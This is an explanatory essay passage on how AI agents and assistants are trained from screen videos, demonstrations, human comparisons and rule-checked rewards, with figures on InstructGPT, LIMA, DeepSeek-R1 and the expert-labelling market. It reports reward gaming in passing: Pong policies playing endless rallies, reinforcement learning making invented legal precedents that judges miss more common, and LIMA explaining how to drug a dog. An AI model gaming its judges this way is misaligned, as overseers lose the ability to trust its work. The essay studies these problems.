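Some actions have no immediate visible effect, such as copying a paragraph, which usually leaves the screen unchanged until the person pastes it, perhaps a minute later. FDM-1's labelling model can use minutes of video to detect the copying. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, an openly available alternative, uses ten screenshots taken over about two seconds, so it would miss the copying unless the paste followed almost immediately.

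Even perfect action labels would not record what the person was trying to do. Baker's Minecraft policy couldn't be told to build or fetch anything because its training data didn't include the players' goals. Adding the players' spoken commentary to the data gave people only weak control over the policy. For the tutorials, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write a purpose for each step, based on the screen, the action and what the presenter said within a minute of it. This works best when presenters explain their actions, as they often do in tutorials, but GPT-5 can invent a plausible reason for an accidental click.

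People also act on information that the game screen doesn't show. NetHack players look up monsters on a wiki in another window. A Minecraft player may walk straight to a chest she filled an hour ago, but Baker's policy received only the last six seconds of video, so nothing in its input would explain her route. A longer memory would help with the chest but not with the wiki, because the wiki never appears in the video.

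Finally, published videos may leave out mistakes. Someone making a spreadsheet tutorial may rehearse it first and cut the two minutes she spent in the wrong menu. The cut can cause the inverse dynamics model to infer the wrong action, since no click leads from the screen before the cut to the screen after it. It also removes an example of someone noticing and correcting a mistake. Even with mistakes kept in their training data, OpenCUA's policies sometimes repeated an ineffective click until they ran out of steps.

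## Language-model assistants: expert answers are scarce even where text is plentiful

Text has the action labels that screen videos lack, but most web text is finished writing, and very little of it shows an expert carrying out a request. A published contract leaves out the client's instructions, the clauses the lawyer considered and dropped, and why she dropped them. A model trained on such pages learns to continue documents, and continuing a request often doesn't fulfill it.

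In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. It wrote three more story assignments, presumably because assignments on the web tend to come in lists. When they showed it some code and asked what one variable was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question roughly half the time.

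### Twenty-eight hours of reading

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens of text. To turn it into an assistant, called InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote 12,725 training examples of the answers a good assistant would give. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers.

The answers averaged 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for the customers', or roughly 555,000 tokens in all. At 250 words a minute, someone could read every answer in 28 hours, whereas GPT-3's training text would take about 1,700 years. The figure of 12,725 also overstates the number of distinct instructions, because some examples share an instruction and differ only in the sample questions and answers included in the prompt.

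### Why so few were enough

GPT-3 already had most of the abilities that the contractors were demonstrating. Brown, Mann and colleagues had found in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that a few demonstrations in the prompt could often get it to perform a task without further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The examples didn't contain the answers to the other questions, so they must have helped mainly by showing what kind of reply was wanted.

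In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities from the text it is first trained on, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they further trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 demonstrations.

Three-quarters of those demonstrations came from websites such as Stack Exchange, where people answer each other's questions, so the web does contain some usable ones, but finding them took a lot of filtering. The researchers kept only top answers from Stack Exchange with a score of at least 10, and removed any that were too short, too long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. They wrote another 200 examples themselves.

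Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts, and rated LIMA's as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. In tests on a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve performance, but more varied prompts and better answers did. Adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's training data cut failures in dialogue from 15 of 42 replies to one of 46.

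These results are impressive for 1,000 examples, but GPT-4 still won outright 57% of the time. The model was also weak where it had few demonstrations. Only 13 examples showed how to refuse a request, and the model responded safely to six of ten prompts with malicious intent. When one user said they planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

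Later work found that the subject of the examples matters too. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of one task, either maths word problems or multi-step questions. The specialised models did much better at their tasks, which would be surprising if later training taught only style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes that much of what changes after the original training is stylistic, but that changes to reasoning may go deeper. A thousand good examples can apparently teach a capable model to behave like an assistant, but not to do every assistant task equally well.

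Zhou's and Ouyang's groups also noticed that their models' answers kept improving after prediction error on held-out demonstrations had started to rise. A question has many good answers, and the error measures only how well the model predicts one person's wording. ChauffeurNet's most accurate predictor drove poorly for a similar reason. This is a reason to train on judgements of quality as well as on demonstrations.

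### Learning a reward from comparisons

A developer can learn a reward from comparisons by showing people two attempts at a task and asking which is better. The developer then trains a network to give higher scores to the attempts people prefer. These people only have to recognise the better attempt, whereas inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can perform the task.

The usual formula is the one that T-REX applies to ranked recordings, known as the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two attempts, the probability that a person prefers A is

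$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose the network gives one answer a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 2.72} = 0.73$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. If she picks the first answer, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks the second, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two rewards closer together or reverses their order. Only the difference between the rewards matters, much as with chess ratings, so adding 100 to both changes nothing.

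In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. People can't demonstrate the movement because their bodies are too different from the robot's, and the researchers didn't see how to write a suitable reward by hand. Their procedure runs the following steps in parallel.

1. The policy controls the robot in a simulator.
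2. Several reward networks score pairs of clips from these attempts, each one to two seconds long. The algorithm selects the pairs on which the networks disagree most.
3. A person picks the better clip, declares a tie or skips the pair. In the experiments with contractors, this took three to five seconds on average.
4. The reward networks train on all the choices so far, allowing a 10% chance that the person chose at random.
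5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the average of the networks' rewards.

The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Each comparison was a choice between two clips, so together they provided at most about 900 bits of information, as much as a short sentence of stored text. That was enough because the comparisons only had to convey what counts as a good backflip, and the robot learned the joint movements through practice.

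Later researchers needed even fewer judgements. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports a double backflip learned from 300. Its reward network takes the sequence of movements as input, because a single moment doesn't show how many turns the robot has completed. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a robot that learned from human ratings and also from one video of a backflip, which had no action labels. With 350 human annotations for each method, it managed one more backflip in eight seconds than a robot trained on comparisons alone.

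### What demonstrations and comparisons each added

InstructGPT combined both sources of guidance. GPT-3 first learned to imitate the 12,725 demonstrations. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward network learned from the rankings. Ranking $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to maximise

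$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ the one that had learned from demonstrations only. The second term penalises answers that have become much more likely than they were under $\pi_{\text{demo}}$. Baker's group restrained their Minecraft policy in a similar way.

Most of the ranked answers came from the model trained on demonstrations. The rankings therefore covered that model's mistakes, which the contractors' own answers would rarely contain. DAgger also covers a policy's mistakes, but it needs an expert to supply the correct action each time.

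Contractors judged GPT-3's answers the worst. GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt did better, the model trained on demonstrations did better still, and the final model, trained on both demonstrations and comparisons, did best. Contractors preferred the final model to the demonstrations-only model 73% of the time, and to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the final model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

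The demonstrations were more useful than their number suggests. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred these models to the one trained only on demonstrations less than 30% of the time. The public tasks are mostly ones a program can grade, such as classification, while customers mainly wanted help with writing and ideas.

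OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives scores for each stage on more specific measures.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness on the TruthfulQA test (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Made-up facts (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

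Demonstrations produced almost all the improvement in toxicity, and comparisons produced all the improvement on TruthfulQA. The comparisons also more than doubled the rate of made-up facts, though it stayed well below GPT-3's. (Ouyang and colleagues give a somewhat higher figure for the final model, 21%.) One possible reason for the increase is that the demonstrations were short, and a model that answers in a sentence has little room to invent anything. Another is that contractors were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness while producing the training data, so they may have rewarded fuller answers that contained made-up facts. OpenAI's scores combine models of different sizes, so they can't show which explanation is right.

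The stages don't fully separate the contributions of demonstrations and comparisons either. The comparisons improved a model that had already learned from demonstrations, so the results don't show what comparisons would have achieved alone. The researchers also used the reward network to choose which version of the demonstrations-only model to keep.

### When judging gets expensive

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours and cost $36 at the American minimum wage, or less than a cent each. If a lawyer who charges $150 an hour spends 20 minutes comparing two legal memos, that comparison costs $50, about 7,000 times as much. This is still cheaper than having her write a memo, unless she wants to be sure that neither memo has missed an important precedent. She may then have to search the case law herself, and comparing the memos would take almost as long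 as writing one.

A judge who doesn't work out the answer can only reward what is visible on the page. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* used GPT-4o to compare answers to maths problems. GPT-4o preferred the answers of the model trained on LIMA's examples to those of the maths specialist, although many of the answers it preferred were wrong. It was following LIMA's general instructions for comparing answers, so a mathematician told to check the arithmetic would probably have done better. Model judges do better on ordinary requests, where Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as crowd workers agreed with one another (82%).

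A model can also learn a bad habit from people's judgements. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect the instruction was partly to blame.

Reinforcement learning makes a judge's blind spots more harmful. Suppose that ten of every 100 memos rely on an invented precedent, and that lawyers notice nine of the ten. Training makes the kind of invention they notice rarer, but it makes the kind they miss more common, because that kind earned a high reward. After enough training, most of the remaining inventions may be ones the lawyers can't spot, even though they check as carefully as before.

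Christiano's group saw a simpler version of this in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and played endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps because people then see the odd behaviour and can rate it lower, but it can't help with errors they don't recognise.

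### Lawyers at $400 an hour

Companies that build language models now pay professionals to write and judge much harder material than InstructGPT's contractors did. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. The headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher rate.

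*Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, reports that Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts for AI developers, advertised $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Most of the work pays less. The average person who trains AI models earns $31 an hour, according to salary data Mercor compiled, and some workers report earning as little as three euros.

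The experts write clinical cases, legal questions and maths problems hard enough that the model gets them wrong, then correct its answers. Some also grade answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. In *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* (gadallon), one freelancer describes earning $300 for a trial task of this kind. A rubric spreads the cost of expertise over thousands of answers, because a doctor can write it once and a lower-paid person or another model can apply it.

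Developers also pay for knowledge that companies keep private. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said in TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* that firms don't want to share data that would help a developer automate their business. Developers therefore hire those firms' former employees, who know how the work is done.

Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, according to a financial document reported by The Information. In *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) relays that about 91% of the revenue came from model developers and that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. At Mercor's stated average rate of $111 an hour, the contractors' share would buy about 3.7 million hours of work, or 3,700 people working full-time for six months.

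The whole market is several times larger. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, an investment research note, lists revenues for seven suppliers that add up to about $5.5 billion a year. This total is rough because the figures are estimates from different years between 2024 and 2026, and some suppliers also sell other data, such as Micro1's videos of household chores.

Foody says that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but other evidence also suggests that suitable experts are hard to find. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who does this work for the supplier Surge AI, told Fast Company that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT and gets the answer in half an hour. As models improve, fewer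 people can write a problem that a model can't already solve.

Expert data is also unevenly spread across occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 29 public tests of AI systems and finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task with at least five test questions. The tests cover five of seven legal occupations but only 12 of 89 in healthcare. Mercor sells tests and training data, and its map omits tests that current models have mastered and everything developers keep private, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

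### Checking answers by rule

For some problems, a program can do the judging. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach in 2025 to train a model to reason with no human demonstrations of reasoning beyond those in its original training text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

For a maths problem, the model must put its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the known answer. For a coding problem, a program can run the model's code. The format reward only requires the model to mark its reasoning as separate from its answer. DeepSeek used no learned reward for these problems, because it had found that models exploit such rewards during long training.

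*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, like the simulated robot hand before it could pick up its hammer. A language model can get some answers right before this training begins because its original training text includes many solutions that people wrote for other reasons.

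This method greatly reduces what an expert has to provide. A mathematician who would need an hour to write out a solution can instead supply just the final number, which can be used to grade as many attempts as needed. But a wrong argument can end in the right number, and a tactful letter or a legal strategy has no final number to check.

The version of DeepSeek's model trained only this way wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company trained the full model by alternating between demonstrations and reinforcement learning. In the last stage, it added rewards learned from preferences to make the model more helpful and safe. To produce many of the later demonstrations, DeepSeek had an earlier version of the model answer each problem several times and kept the correct answers.

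Filtering of this kind probably explains why model-written demonstrations can work much better than they did in LIMA's comparison. The 52,000 machine-written examples that did worse than LIMA's 1,000 had no answer key to check them against, so their mistakes stayed in the training data. A model can produce good demonstrations almost without limit when a program can remove the mistakes, but otherwise someone has to check them.

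Automatic checking hasn't made experts redundant so far. Mercor's revenue was still growing by 70% a year well after DeepSeek published its method. Experts are still needed partly because people have to write the problems, answers and rubrics that the checking depends on. That may change, as some researchers expect models to practise in simulated software instead of relying on human feedback for some tasks. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a company that designs such environments. But a person still has to define success in these environments, for example by specifying which flight a model should book, before the software can check the result.

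### When nobody can demonstrate or judge

Suppose a model proposes a treatment for a disease so rare that no doctor has treated more than three patients with it. No doctor can write the ideal answer for the model to imitate or readily say which of two proposals is better, and the patients' results may take years to arrive. Demonstrations and comparisons are then both scarce, and it is also hard to oversee the model in the usual way, by having an expert review its work.

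There is some evidence that training on easier tasks carries over to ones that nobody has supervised. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although its training examples were about 96% English and very few involved code. Ouyang and colleagues consider this important because it would cost too much to supervise a model on every task. But many people can read French and check whether a story follows its instructions, so the result doesn't show whether good behaviour also spreads to tasks that nobody is able to judge.

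Another approach is to divide the work into parts that people can judge. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI project on summarising books as an example of a task that is hard to evaluate directly. In that project, people judged summaries of short passages, and the model then summarised the summaries. This approach depends on being able to judge the parts separately. A doctor could check each dose in the treatment plan and still miss a dangerous interaction between two drugs.

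Human judgement is unreliable even for ordinary requests. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time when choosing between two answers, compared with 50% by chance. They also generally skipped tasks that needed expertise they didn't have, so there was the least data on the tasks that were hardest to judge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't directly address problems that would arise only with systems more capable than people.

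Researchers can study the problem before it becomes unavoidable by choosing tasks that experts can still judge, having non-experts supervise the training, and then asking the experts to judge the result. If the experts approve, the non-experts' supervision was good enough. The comparison of maths answers resembles a small part of this experiment, with GPT-4o as the non-expert and an answer key as the expert. GPT-4o preferred the model that gave more wrong answers.
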